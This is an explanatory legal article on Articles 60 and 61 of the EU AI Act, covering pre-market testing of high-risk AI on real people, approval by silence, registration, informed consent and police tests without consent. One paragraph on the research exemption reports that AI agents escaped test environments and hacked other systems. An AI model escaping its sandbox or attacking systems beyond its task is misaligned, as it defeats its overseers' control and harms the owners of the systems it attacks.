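# Testing high-risk AI on real people before it is sold: Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

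## What Article 60 allows, for which systems and since when

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act allows the developer of a high-risk AI system to test it on real people, in real use, before putting it on the market. A software firm could run a new hiring tool on real job applicants, or have a grading system mark real exams, before anyone has shown that the system meets the Act's requirements. The firm needs a written plan, a national authority's approval and, except in some police work, the consent of the people involved, which Article 61 regulates. The firm does not have to join an AI regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a system.

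### The check before sale

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI much as EU law regulates products such as toys and lifts. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 5 bans a few practices, and the strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of.

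Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which the law firm Taylor Wessing summarizes as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The products are those covered by Annex I, a list of EU product laws. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is itself the product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them matters a lot for testing. Section A covers toys, lifts and medical devices, among others, and the Act applies in full to high-risk AI in those products, with limited exceptions. Section B covers aircraft, road vehicles, trains, ships,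 farm vehicles and, since July 2026, machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in Section B products, because the laws for those sectors will eventually contain equivalent requirements.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Providers of other Annex III systems carry out the assessment themselves.

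### Why a test needs a rule at all

Some of this is hard to demonstrate without real users. Whether recruiters will overrule a bad recommendation depends on the recruiters and how busy they are, which no test set can show. Yet the law requires the assessment to come before the provider hands the tool to recruiters. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a system for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use to a deployer, such as an employer, or for the provider's own use. A free pilot can easily meet either definition. Calling the product a "beta" doesn't change that, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026).

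Article 3(57), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, defines real-world testing as a temporary trial in which a system does the job it is intended for, outside a laboratory or simulation. The test must aim to gather reliable data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. It does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided it meets all the conditions of Article 60, or of Article 57 if it takes place in a sandbox.

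Under that wording, a firm's pilot does not fit the definition if its only purpose is to find out whether customers will pay, since that has nothing to do with conformity. A provider that misses even one condition also loses the protection, and its test may count as an unlawful launch.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a company can train a policing model and benchmark it for years without the Act applying to that work. The last sentence of the paragraph excludes testing in real-world conditions from this exemption, because people outside the company then start to bear the consequences. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it makes no exception for real-world testing. A university system built only for a study may therefore stay outside the Act even when the study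 takes place in the field. A firm that means to sell its system later can hardly rely on this second exemption.

The scope of the research exemption came into dispute in autumn 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports". Article 60 does not clearly settle the dispute, because it provides for planned tests of high-risk systems for their intended purpose. An agent that leaves a closed environment may be neither a high-risk system nor part of any test its developer meant to run in the real world.

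### Where the rule came from

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no such route. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added it in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Draft Articles 54a and 54b of that text later became Articles 60 and 61. The cover note described them as permitting "unsupervised real world testing", in contrast to testing in a sandbox, which an authority supervises.

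The position that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 had no equivalent provision. In a note that July, the Council of the EU (2023) recorded the gap and asked governments whether they would accept more control by national authorities and stricter data protection to keep the provision.

The Council had wanted to exempt all research and development from the Act. The sentence that excludes real-world testing from the exemption comes from Parliament's text, as a comparison table of 24 November 2023 shows (Council of the EU, 2023). The final law therefore combines Parliament's position, which brought such tests under the Act, with the Council's, which gave providers a way to run them without a sandbox.

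The compromise required extra safeguards. Most of them appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note dated 17 October.

| | Council draft, December 2022 | Compromise draft, October 2023 | Final Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The test may go ahead if the authority does not object within 30 days | The authority must approve; 45 days of silence count as approval | The authority must approve; 30 days of silence count as approval, unless national law has no tacit approval |
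| Duration | At most 12 months | 6 months, plus up to 6 more after notice and an explanation | As in the compromise |
| Withdrawing consent | The provider may go on using data it obtained before the withdrawal | The subject may demand deletion of personal data | As in the compromise |
| Police tests without consent | No negative effect on the subject | The same, and the plan must analyse in detail why there will be none | No negative effect, and deletion of personal data after the test |

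The final text is clearly stricter than the Council's draft on duration and consent, although a test can still last a year in total. The approval rules changed less than they seem to have. Under the 2022 draft, a test could proceed if the authority did nothing for 30 days, and that remains true in any country whose law recognises tacit approval. However, an authority that does answer must now take a decision, and countries without tacit approval can insist on one. The final Article 60 does not include the detailed analysis for police tests that the October compromise would have made part of the plan.

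Recital 141 of the Act's preamble keeps the Council's reasoning almost word for word. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, the regime is meant to accelerate the development and marketing of high-risk systems, with protection as a condition because the testing may affect individuals. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, a law firm's copy of the full text, lists guarantees including informed consent, a plan, registration, a time limit and outputs that people can reverse and disregard. The recital does not include the obvious argument that field tests will make systems safer.

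### From hiring tools to medical devices

As enacted in 2024, Article 60 covered only Annex III systems. The developer of an exam-grading system could test under it, but the developer of AI for a medical device could not unless the device also had an Annex III use, such as emotion recognition. The Digital Omnibus rewrote the article's first two paragraphs to include high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I. Article 60 still excludes Section B products, but a new Article 60a lets member states set up their own testing frameworks for them.

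The final Omnibus moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B, so the maker of an AI safety component for an industrial press can now test it in real-world conditions only if its government adopts a framework. Before the proposal was adopted, Taylor Wessing had listed machinery first among the products that would gain access to Article 60.

For Section A products, the new right to test adds to existing product law without replacing any of it. Suppose a company has built software that reads scans and flags tumours, and the software counts as both a medical device and high-risk AI. The AI Act deals with risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour, while the medical device regulation governs the software as a device. Approval under Article 60 covers only the requirements of the AI Act. Article 3(57) provides that a test is not a market launch "within the meaning of this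 Regulation", which leaves open whether it is one under other laws. Article 60(1) also preserves EU and national law on the real-world testing of such products. If medical device law requires a further authorisation before anyone tries the software on patients, the company needs that too.

The Commission also cannot waive Article 60's conditions for the company on the ground that medical device law already protects patients. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where Section A laws offer equivalent protection and the AI Act's requirements can therefore be reduced. But that power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25.

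### The dates, and who has a reason to test now

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in Article 113. None of the exceptions in Article 113, original or new, covers the chapter on innovation, which contains both articles. The Omnibus widened Article 60 with effect from 27 July, so the narrower 2024 version never applied.

The Omnibus postponed the requirements that a test is supposed to check to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under Annex I. It also postponed Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. Annex III and Section A probably already determine which systems may use Article 60, but the drafting is untidy. Read literally, it would mean that no high-risk systems exist yet and that Article 60 has nothing to apply to.

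The gap weakens the case for using Article 60 today. The article's main legal benefit is that a test does not count as a launch, but for now launching an Annex III system triggers none of the postponed requirements. The maker of a hiring tool can therefore sell it without meeting them. Article 111(2) gives providers another reason to sell early. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model may follow without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that starts selling a tool in November 2027 keeps this advantage, but would lose it by spending the year testing and first selling the tool in January 2028.

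Meanwhile, the conditions of Article 60 already apply to anyone who tests. Until December 2027, a firm that tries its hiring tool on a few hundred consenting applicants therefore faces stricter requirements under the Act than a firm that sells the tool to employers across Europe. This is probably an unintended result of postponing one chapter of the Act but not another.

Providers still have reasons to test early. A provider that will not be ready to sell before December 2027 needs its evidence by then, and a test can take a year. The exemption for early sellers may not last, because a significant design change ends it and many AI products change often. Makers of medical devices cannot rely on an early sale in the same way, because medical device law applies to them regardless of the AI Act's dates.

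Even these providers would be testing against incomplete standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A provider testing now has to work out for itself what numerical thresholds would meet the Act's general requirements on accuracy or human oversight. Taylor Wessing also doubted that Article 60's long list of conditions was compatible with its aim of encouraging innovation. Few providers of Annex III systems are likely to test under Article 60 and find out while selling remains the easier option.

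## How a test is approved, run and stopped

Suppose a small software company has built a tool that ranks CVs and wants to test it with one employer, a private logistics firm. The company files its testing plan on 1 March 2027 and hopes to start on 1 April.

### The plan and where it goes

Article 3(53) defines the real-world testing plan as a document that describes the test's aims, methods, place, population, duration, monitoring, organisation and conduct. In its plan for the CV tool, the company might state how many applications the tool will rank, at which sites and in which months. It might also promise to count how often recruiters overrule the ranking and to compare the scores of men and women.

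Article 60(1) requires the Commission to specify the testing plan's contents in an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law, but sets no deadline. A search found no such act as of early December 2026, though one may exist. The Omnibus kept this duty while scrapping similar ones. For example, the European Union replaced a binding template for providers' post-sale monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template. Without common rules, authorities in two countries could expect quite different testing plans.

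The company may therefore want to talk to the authority before it files. National authorities may give advice on the Act, especially to small firms. But Kilian (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, told a committee of the German parliament that the government's bill to implement the Act left it unclear whether a company could have a structured, confidential exchange with the authority before the formal procedure began. Robert Kilian, a board member of the KI-Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, asked for a right to such an exchange.

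The company submits the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place, even if the company is based elsewhere. In Germany this is normally the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, under the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which the Bundesgesetzblatt published five days before Article 60 began to apply. If the employer were a city council, the company would have to file the plan with a state-level authority instead of the federal one. Kilian warned that the states might interpret the Act differently because the Bundesnetzagentur's guidelines do not bind them.

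The Omnibus has made it harder for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model to know which authority to apply to. The Commission's AI Office now has sole power to supervise many such systems, including hiring tools. But Article 60 still requires companies to submit the test plan to the national authority, and the amended Act leaves open which of the two approves the test. A company in that position would be wise to write to both.

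### Approval, sometimes by silence

The authority must approve both the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, Article 60(4)(b) treats both as approved. But if national law does not provide for tacit approval, the company has to wait for a decision, and Article 60 sets no deadline for one.

In the example, the 30 days end on 31 March if the day of filing does not count. If the authority has not answered by then, the company can start the test on 1 April, unless the country does not allow tacit approval. In that case the company must wait for a decision, and if the authority gives its approval on 31 May, the test can start on 1 June at the earliest.

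Germany appears to allow tacit approval. KI-Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) places the rule in § 14(2) of the draft German law, and Kilian places it in § 14 of the bill that went to parliament in March 2026. The final law dates from 22 July, so a provider should check that the clause is unchanged. It is less clear which countries require an explicit decision, because that depends on each country's administrative law.

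The Act does not define an "answer". A letter asking for a missing annex may well count as one, which would prevent approval by silence, and Article 60 has no rule on when the 30 days would start again. Article 76(4) refers to an "objection" under Article 60(4)(b), which does not mention objections. The word is probably left over from the Council's 2022 draft. An authority that objects must still give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the objection.

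Approval by silence is risky if authorities lack the staff to read a plan within a month. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements, citing the late establishment of national authorities as one reason, but it did not postpone Article 60. Germany's bill provided for 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, about 33 of them for specialist work. Kilian compared this with Spain's AI agency, which has around 55 staff, a somewhat narrower remit and a much smaller industry to supervise. He also cited surveys suggesting that 20 to 40 percent of the AI systems companies use could be high-risk. Those surveys do not show how many providers will apply for a test, and few may do so as long as selling a system is easier than testing it.

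Kilian nevertheless welcomed tacit approval, because small firms depend on outside finance and must reach the market quickly. In a separate statement, KI-Bundesverband (2026) called the rule a strong signal against delays that hold back innovation. The association represents companies that would benefit from the rule, but delays do hurt them. In the example, waiting for a decision takes two months longer, during which the company has to pay its staff and the employer may fill its vacancies without the tool.

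The authority may also inspect the test without warning and stop it later, but this only partly defends the rule, because an inspection takes more staff time than reading a plan. The authority also cannot stop a test merely because it would have refused the plan. Article 76(3) requires a serious incident or other grounds for believing that the test breaches the conditions of Articles 60 and 61. A bad plan will usually breach one of these broad conditions, but if nobody at the authority has read the plan, the breach may be discovered only when someone complains or is harmed.

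If a question counts as an answer, an overstretched authority could quickly sort the plans and send questions about the most worrying ones. That would be better than letting them be approved unread, although firms would lose some of the certainty the 30-day rule gives them.

### Registration

The company must also register the test under an identification number that is unique across the EU. Annex IX lists the information it has to supply and keep up to date:

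- the identification number
- the names and contact details of the provider and of the deployers involved
- a brief description of the system and its intended purpose
- a summary of the main features of the testing plan
- information on any suspension or termination of the test

The company needs the test's identification number before it recruits its first applicant, because Article 61 requires it to give subjects that number when it asks for their consent.

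Under Article 71(4), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public. For systems used in policing, migration and border control, providers register the test in a secure section of the EU database and leave out the summary of the testing plan. Only the Commission and the authorities responsible for those areas can read that section, and the provider cannot choose to make the entry public. Tests of critical infrastructure systems go into a national register.

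An outsider therefore cannot use the database to find out whether anyone has run a test under Article 60. They would have to learn this from someone involved, such as the provider, the employer or the authority.

The Omnibus did not adapt Annex IX when it extended Article 60 to products covered by Section A of Annex I. The annex's heading still refers only to systems listed in Annex III, and its list is the same as in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9*, which predates the amendment. Article 71(1) also describes the database as one for Annex III systems. Yet Article 60(4)(c) requires the maker of AI for a medical device to register its test too. The five items in Annex IX fit a medical device well enough, so the gap is mostly formal. But a test is not valid without registration, so a careful manufacturer would ask the authority to confirm in writing how to register.

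### The employer, the overseers and the data

Article 60 allows a provider to test alone or with one or more deployers. The CV company needs the logistics firm as a deployer, so it must give the firm instructions for use and all information relevant to the firm's decision to take part. The two must also sign an agreement on their roles and responsibilities. A sensible agreement would settle who informs the applicants, who stores the CVs and who can switch the tool off.

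Both firms must oversee the test through suitably qualified people with the necessary capacity, training and authority. A junior recruiter who has to clear 200 applications a day and needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking would be unlikely to qualify. This condition matters for the results as well as for the applicants, because the test can't show whether human oversight works if the recruiter can't overrule the tool.

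A company based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in the EU. It may send test data to a country outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. This rule, in Article 60(4)(e), covers all data collected for the test, but it matters most for personal data such as CVs, which EU data protection rules already cover. If the tool runs on servers in the United States, the company needs to arrange those safeguards before it sends any applicant's CV there.

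### Six months, and six more

A test may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months by notifying the authority in advance and explaining why it needs the time. The table shows the dates for the CV tool. The right-hand column assumes that the authority decides on 31 May.

| | Silence counts as approval | National law requires a decision |
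|---|---|---|
| Plan filed | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Approval | End of 31 March 2027 | 31 May 2027 |
| Test starts | 1 April 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| First limit, and last day to notify an extension | 30 September 2027 | 30 November 2027 |
| High-risk requirements begin to apply to Annex III systems | 2 December 2027, in the test's ninth month | 2 December 2027, in the test's seventh month |
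| Last limit | 31 March 2028 | 31 May 2028 |

The six months run from the start of testing, so the late decision does not shorten the test. Article 60 has no rule that pauses this period during a suspension, so a suspension probably leaves less time for testing.

On either timetable, an extended test is still running on 2 December 2027. The company does not have to bring the test version into full compliance that day, because a valid test does not count as a launch. But from then on, breaching Article 60's conditions could count as launching a high-risk system without the required conformity assessment.

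The authority does not have to approve the extension. Because the original approval can be tacit, a test can last a year without any official having read the plan or the reasons for extending it. The authority can still intervene, though. A test that runs longer than necessary breaches Article 60(4)(f), so a weak explanation gives the authority grounds to stop it. The notice also arrives when there are six months of results to ask about, which makes it a good time for an inspection. Requiring a second approval would add little if the authority inspects then, and if it lacks the staff to inspect, the second approval would probably be tacit too.

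### When something goes wrong

The provider must report any serious incident to the authority under Article 73. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which are the most likely incidents in a test of a hiring tool.

Suppose the employer notices on 12 July 2027 that the tool marks down applicants who have taken parental leave, and that this breaches EU discrimination law. The company must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the tool caused or probably caused the breach, and within 15 days at the latest. The 15 days can start when the employer becomes aware of the incident, even if the company does not yet know, so the deadline may be 27 July. Their agreement should therefore require the employer to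 tell the company about such incidents at once.

Companies must report a death within ten days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches. Companies that the AI Office supervises report to it.

The company must also reduce the risk immediately. If it cannot, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. Acting quickly can conflict with Article 73(6), which says the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Retraining the CV tool overnight could destroy the evidence of why it penalised parental leave. Switching the tool off and keeping a copy would be safer.

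The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission and, after a fundamental-rights breach, inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

### What the authority can do

The authority can investigate a test even if no incident has occurred. Article 60(6) requires member states to give it the power to demand information from the provider, make unannounced inspections on site or remotely, and check how the provider is running the test. For example, it could ask the CV company for every case in which a recruiter overruled the ranking, then visit the logistics firm to see whether recruiters have time to read the CVs themselves.

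Article 76(3) allows the market surveillance authority to suspend or end a test if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds for thinking that the test breaches the conditions. It can also order the provider or the employer to change any aspect of the test, but it is not obliged to act. The information can come from a third party, so a rejected applicant or a trade union could prompt an order.

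An order applies only in the authority's own country, so a German order would not stop a test the company was also running in Austria. The German authority would have to send its reasons to the Austrian authority, which would then make its own decision. As with an objection to the plan, the authority must tell the company the reasons for an order and how to challenge it.

### The end of the test and its results

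The provider must have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if an incident ends the test. A recall can mean disabling the system as well as physically returning it, so the provider could recall an online CV tool by closing the employer's access.

The provider must then notify the authority of the end of the test and its final outcomes. Article 60(8) sets no format or deadline for the notice.

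Article 60(9) makes the provider liable under existing EU and national liability law for damage caused during the test. The authority's approval does not remove that liability. But Article 60 does not make claims easier. An applicant who misses out on a job because of the tool has to find a basis for compensation in the ordinary law of the country concerned.

Article 60 does not require anyone to publish the results. Commenting on a German bill on regulatory sandboxes, Fetic (2026) argued that without a duty to publish, only the state and individual participants learn the findings, and the participants may gain a competitive advantage from privileged access to regulators. Fetic proposed compulsory final reports, written in general terms and without trade secrets. The argument about privileged access is weaker for Article 60 because the provider may hear nothing from the authority. A better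 reason to publish is that other developers and employers could learn from failures. If the CV company finds that its tool penalises parental leave and drops it without publishing the finding, the next company may repeat the mistake on other applicants.

However, a provider may be reluctant to test an unfinished product if its failures will become public, and the Act obliges authorities to protect trade secrets. Even without publication, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents on Annex III systems from the authority. But buyers and applicants have no such right, and the public database entry that a provider must make before selling an Annex III system need not include test results. Publishing a short summary in general terms would address most of the concern about trade secrets and take little extra work, because the provider already has to report the outcomes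 to the authority.

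## What protects the people in the test

The applicants to the logistics firm have no say in whether the authority approves the test. Their main protection is that the company may not use their CVs in the test until they agree.

### What applicants must know before they agree

The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires freely given, informed consent from each subject before that person takes part. The subject must first receive concise, clear, relevant and understandable information about:

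- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test, including how long their part in it should last
- their rights, in particular to refuse and to withdraw
- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard the system's outputs
- the test's identification number, and contact details for the provider or its legal representative

The consent must be dated and documented, and the subject or their legal representative must receive a copy. Article 61 does not mention a signature, so the employer could probably add a page to its online application form, record the date of each answer and email a copy to the applicant. A line buried in the terms and conditions would not be enough, because the Act defines informed consent as a "specific, unambiguous and voluntary" expression of willingness to take part in a particular test.

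The list includes inconvenience but not risk. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has similar wording on consent, requires researchers to explain the risks too. The Act's definition of informed consent, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, narrows this gap by requiring information on every aspect of the test that is relevant to the person's decision. If an earlier version of the CV tool ranked women lower, applicants would want to know, so the company should tell them.

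### Leaving the test

Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged for it. Under Article 60(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they can also demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Withdrawal does not affect "the activities already carried out".

Suppose an applicant agrees to the test on 3 April, the tool ranks her CV on 10 April and she withdraws from the test on 20 April. The company must stop testing the tool on her CV and, if she asks, delete her data. It does not have to redo the ranking of the other applicants, and it can probably keep statistics that no longer identify her. If it has already retrained the tool on her CV, the Act does not settle whether it must remove what the model learned from it. The employer should keep considering her application for the vacancy, since losing that chance would be a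 detriment.

Article 60(5) requires deletion of her data only if she requests it, whereas recital 141, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, suggests that withdrawing is enough. Only the article is binding, so she should ask for deletion explicitly. But if she suspects discrimination, her score may be her best evidence, so she would do better to request a copy of her data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) before having the data deleted.

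### Consent to the test and consent to data processing

Recital 141 distinguishes consent to take part in a test from consent to processing personal data. EU data protection law still applies under Article 2(7) of the Act, as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The company therefore needs both the applicant's agreement to take part and a legal basis under the GDPR for processing the CV.

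Consent is one of several legal bases in the GDPR. The company might rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it would still need each applicant's consent to the test. That consent does not allow the company to use the CV to develop a different product.

The difference matters most when people cannot refuse freely. Under the GDPR, a company can then look for a legal basis other than consent. Outside law enforcement, Article 60 offers no alternative to consent, so if the applicants' consent is not free, the company cannot lawfully test the tool on them.

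### Can a job applicant say no?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because that consent is unlikely to be free. Its Guidelines 05/2020 concern data processing, not AI tests, but Article 61 also requires consent to be freely given. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, explained the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools by the "imbalance of power" there, according to *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch.

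A workable reading of the consent requirement is that applicants can consent freely if refusing does not disadvantage them in any way. If no applicant could ever consent freely, nobody could test a hiring tool on real applicants, and lawmakers can hardly have intended that when they opened Article 60 to hiring tools.

This is difficult to arrange, because recruiters who see a ranking beside only some CVs can tell who refused. The company could avoid this by ranking only a random half of the applicants who agree, so that a missing ranking no longer reveals a refusal. It would then need more applicants to get the same amount of data. The results might also be skewed, because people who expect the tool to treat them unfairly may be the most likely to refuse.

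Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, take a more favourable view of Article 60. They argue that regulation can support innovation, citing informed consent, oversight and withdrawal without penalty. Two of the four authors list affiliations with the online classifieds group Adevinta. Their paper does not examine the harder question of whether someone who needs a job can refuse.

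### Age, disability and ethical review

Article 60(4)(g) requires "appropriate" protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but does not define "appropriate". For the CV tool, such protection might mean a consent page that works with a screen reader and a check that the tool does not penalise career gaps caused by illness.

The Act does not make clear who must consent when the subject of a test is a child. If a company tests an exam-grading system on 15-year-olds, Article 61(1) requires consent from "the subjects", and the article mentions a legal representative only as someone who may receive a copy of the consent record. Article 60(5) allows a representative to withdraw a subject from the test, which suggests that a parent can also give consent. The Act sets no age at which a pupil can consent alone, so the company would have to check national law.

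Statewatch objects that the provision leaves out other kinds of vulnerability. An asylum seeker or someone deep in debt may find it as hard to refuse as a teenager would. The Act covers this kind of vulnerability in Article 5, which bans certain systems that exploit a person's "social or economic situation". That ban also applies during tests, but it does not require extra care for such people. The requirement of free consent fills part of the gap, because a benefit claimant who agrees only for fear of losing payments has not consented freely.

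Article 60(3) keeps any ethical review that EU or national law already requires but does not add one. A hospital testing software that flags tumours may well need approval from an ethics committee under medical device law, while a company testing a tool that screens CVs probably does not. For that company, the market surveillance authority may be the only outside body that looks at the consent form before the test, and the plan can be approved by default if the authority does not reply.

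### Undoing a rejection

A provider may test a system only if its predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". The Council of the EU's 2022 draft had "reversed or disregarded", but the October 2023 compromise changed "or" to "and", as the Council's comparison of the two texts shows. A recruiter can easily disregard a ranking by reading the CVs without it, but reversing the ranking may be harder.

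Suppose the employer rejects a low-ranked applicant on 20 April and someone else starts the job on 1 May. On 10 May the applicant asks for a review, and the recruiter agrees that the ranking was wrong. The company can correct the ranking, but the employer can't normally dismiss the new employee to give the applicant the job.

The text does not settle whether the condition covers only the output itself or also its consequences, such as the lost job. On the narrower reading, correcting the ranking would be enough. But a provider could then meet the condition by editing a database, and the word "effectively" would add very little. Recital 141 supports the broader reading, because it gives the possible consequences of a test for individuals as the reason for the safeguards.

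On the broader reading, the check has to come before the employer fills the post. A second recruiter who has not seen the ranking could read every low-ranked CV before any rejections go out. Alternatively, the tool could run in the background while recruiters decide without it. That would leave nothing to reverse, but the test could not show whether recruiters defer to the tool too readily. Likewise, a doctor should read each scan before the tumour software's result affects treatment, because nobody can reverse a late diagnosis.

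The lost job also illustrates a broader argument in "Testbed Europe", the September 2026 essay on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The essay argues that the Act both regulates experiments with AI and creates an infrastructure for them, and so determines where they take place, whose knowledge counts, how learning spreads and "who bears technological uncertainty". The author concedes that much of this infrastructure is not yet operating, which limits what anyone can say about its effects.

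Article 60 leaves the applicant with more of that uncertainty than the provider, which gains the evidence it needs to sell its product. The applicant may never know whether they lost the job because of the tool, which makes the provider's liability hard to enforce. Consent can justify this arrangement only if the applicant understood the risk and could refuse it.

### Police tests without consent

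Article 60(4)(i) allows testing without consent only "in the case of law enforcement" and only where seeking consent "would prevent the AI system from being tested".

The Act defines law enforcement as work by law enforcement authorities, or on their behalf, to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties, including protecting public security. A contractor testing software for the police can therefore use the exception, but a supermarket testing cameras against shoplifters for itself cannot. Article 60(4)(i) does not mention migration, asylum or border control, although the rules on non-public registration do. A test of software that assesses asylum claims therefore needs consent unless the work also counts as law enforcement.

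The word "prevent" suggests that higher costs or fewer participants would not justify the exception. If it does apply, the test can go ahead without consent, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and their personal data must be deleted afterward.

| | Test with consent | Police test without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Information under Article 61 | Before the person takes part | None required |
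| Leaving the test | At any time | No consent to withdraw |
| Deletion of personal data | When the subject withdraws and asks for it | After the test, without a request |
| Effect on the subject | Outputs must be reversible | Outputs must be reversible, and there must be no negative effect |

The Council presidency explained in October 2023 that police might not be able to obtain consent beforehand. Statewatch objects that the Act lets police experiment on people without their knowledge. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had described the Council's position as exempting law enforcement from the duty to obtain consent. The exemption is narrower than CDT's description suggests, but the police and their suppliers will be the first to judge whether it applies.

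In *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement* (2025), digital law researcher Michael Kolain finds it unclear when asking for consent would prevent a test that has no negative effect on anyone. Kolain also asks, without answering, how police could obtain data from people who do not actively take part. For sandbox tests, Kolain suggests using volunteers, who could walk around a protected area to test gait recognition or provide their social media profiles to test a scraping tool.

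If volunteers can supply the evidence, police can hardly argue that asking for consent would prevent the test. But volunteers know they are being watched, and they may differ from the people the police will later look for, so the results may not be a good guide to how the system performs on an ordinary street.

Taken literally, the ban on negative effects means that police can test without consent only if they do not act on the results. Suppose they test face-search software on recorded footage from a station and it correctly finds a wanted man. If officers arrest him because of the match, the outcome of the test has had a negative effect on him, and Article 60 makes no exception for correct matches or serious crimes. A court might hesitate to apply the ban to a murder suspect, but the duty to delete the data supports the literal reading, since police could not keep the match as evidence.

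### Passers-by

Article 60 does not lift Article 5's restrictions for tests. Article 5 bans police from using real-time face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a suspect in certain serious crimes. Statewatch notes that even for those purposes, national law must allow it and police need prior authorisation except in urgent cases.

Other camera systems may be tested in public, where it matters who counts as a subject. Suppose a company tests emotion-recognition cameras in a shopping centre with twenty volunteers, and 5,000 other shoppers walk past the cameras. The Act defines a subject as a natural person "who participates" in the test. If that word has its everyday meaning, the 5,000 shoppers are not subjects. The company then needs consent only from the volunteers, and the shoppers, who know least about the test, have none of the rights that Article 60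 gives to subjects.

The police exception uses the word "subjects" for people who have not consented, which suggests a wider meaning that includes people who never agreed to take part. On this reading, the company needs consent from everyone whose face the system analyses, and would have to close off part of the shopping centre. This is an inference from the wording, but it fits the purpose of the safeguards better. The GDPR protects the shoppers' personal data on either reading. Since the testing plan must describe the population involved, the authority can ask about passers-by before it approves the test.

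The wider reading would also matter at borders. Statewatch describes EU-funded research projects in Greece that flew drones in the Orestiada region and tested technology designed to see through foliage in Evros. It asks whether authorities could avoid the rules on real-world testing by calling such deployments research. That should not work for high-risk systems, because the exemption for research before sale excludes real-world tests. Annex III includes AI for detecting people in border control. People crossing a forest are unlikely to have given consent, and the police exception does not cover border control alone, so such a test would be lawful under Article 60 only if it also counted as law enforcement. Authorities may find it easier to avoid the rules through the separate exemption for purely scientific systems.

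### Finding out and complaining

People who consent receive the test's identification number and someone to contact. People whom police test without consent receive neither, and they cannot read the non-public register. Statewatch points out that police data protection law also allows authorities to delay, restrict or omit information in some cases. These subjects notice nothing if the police follow the rules, but if the police break them, someone may be stopped in the street without learning that a test was the reason.

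Eguiluz and colleagues note that people affected by AI can complain to market surveillance authorities. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been breached complain, without having to show that they were a test subject. A campaign group could complain on the basis of a leaked contract. For police systems, the authority is normally the data protection authority, according to Kolain, and it can inspect the test.

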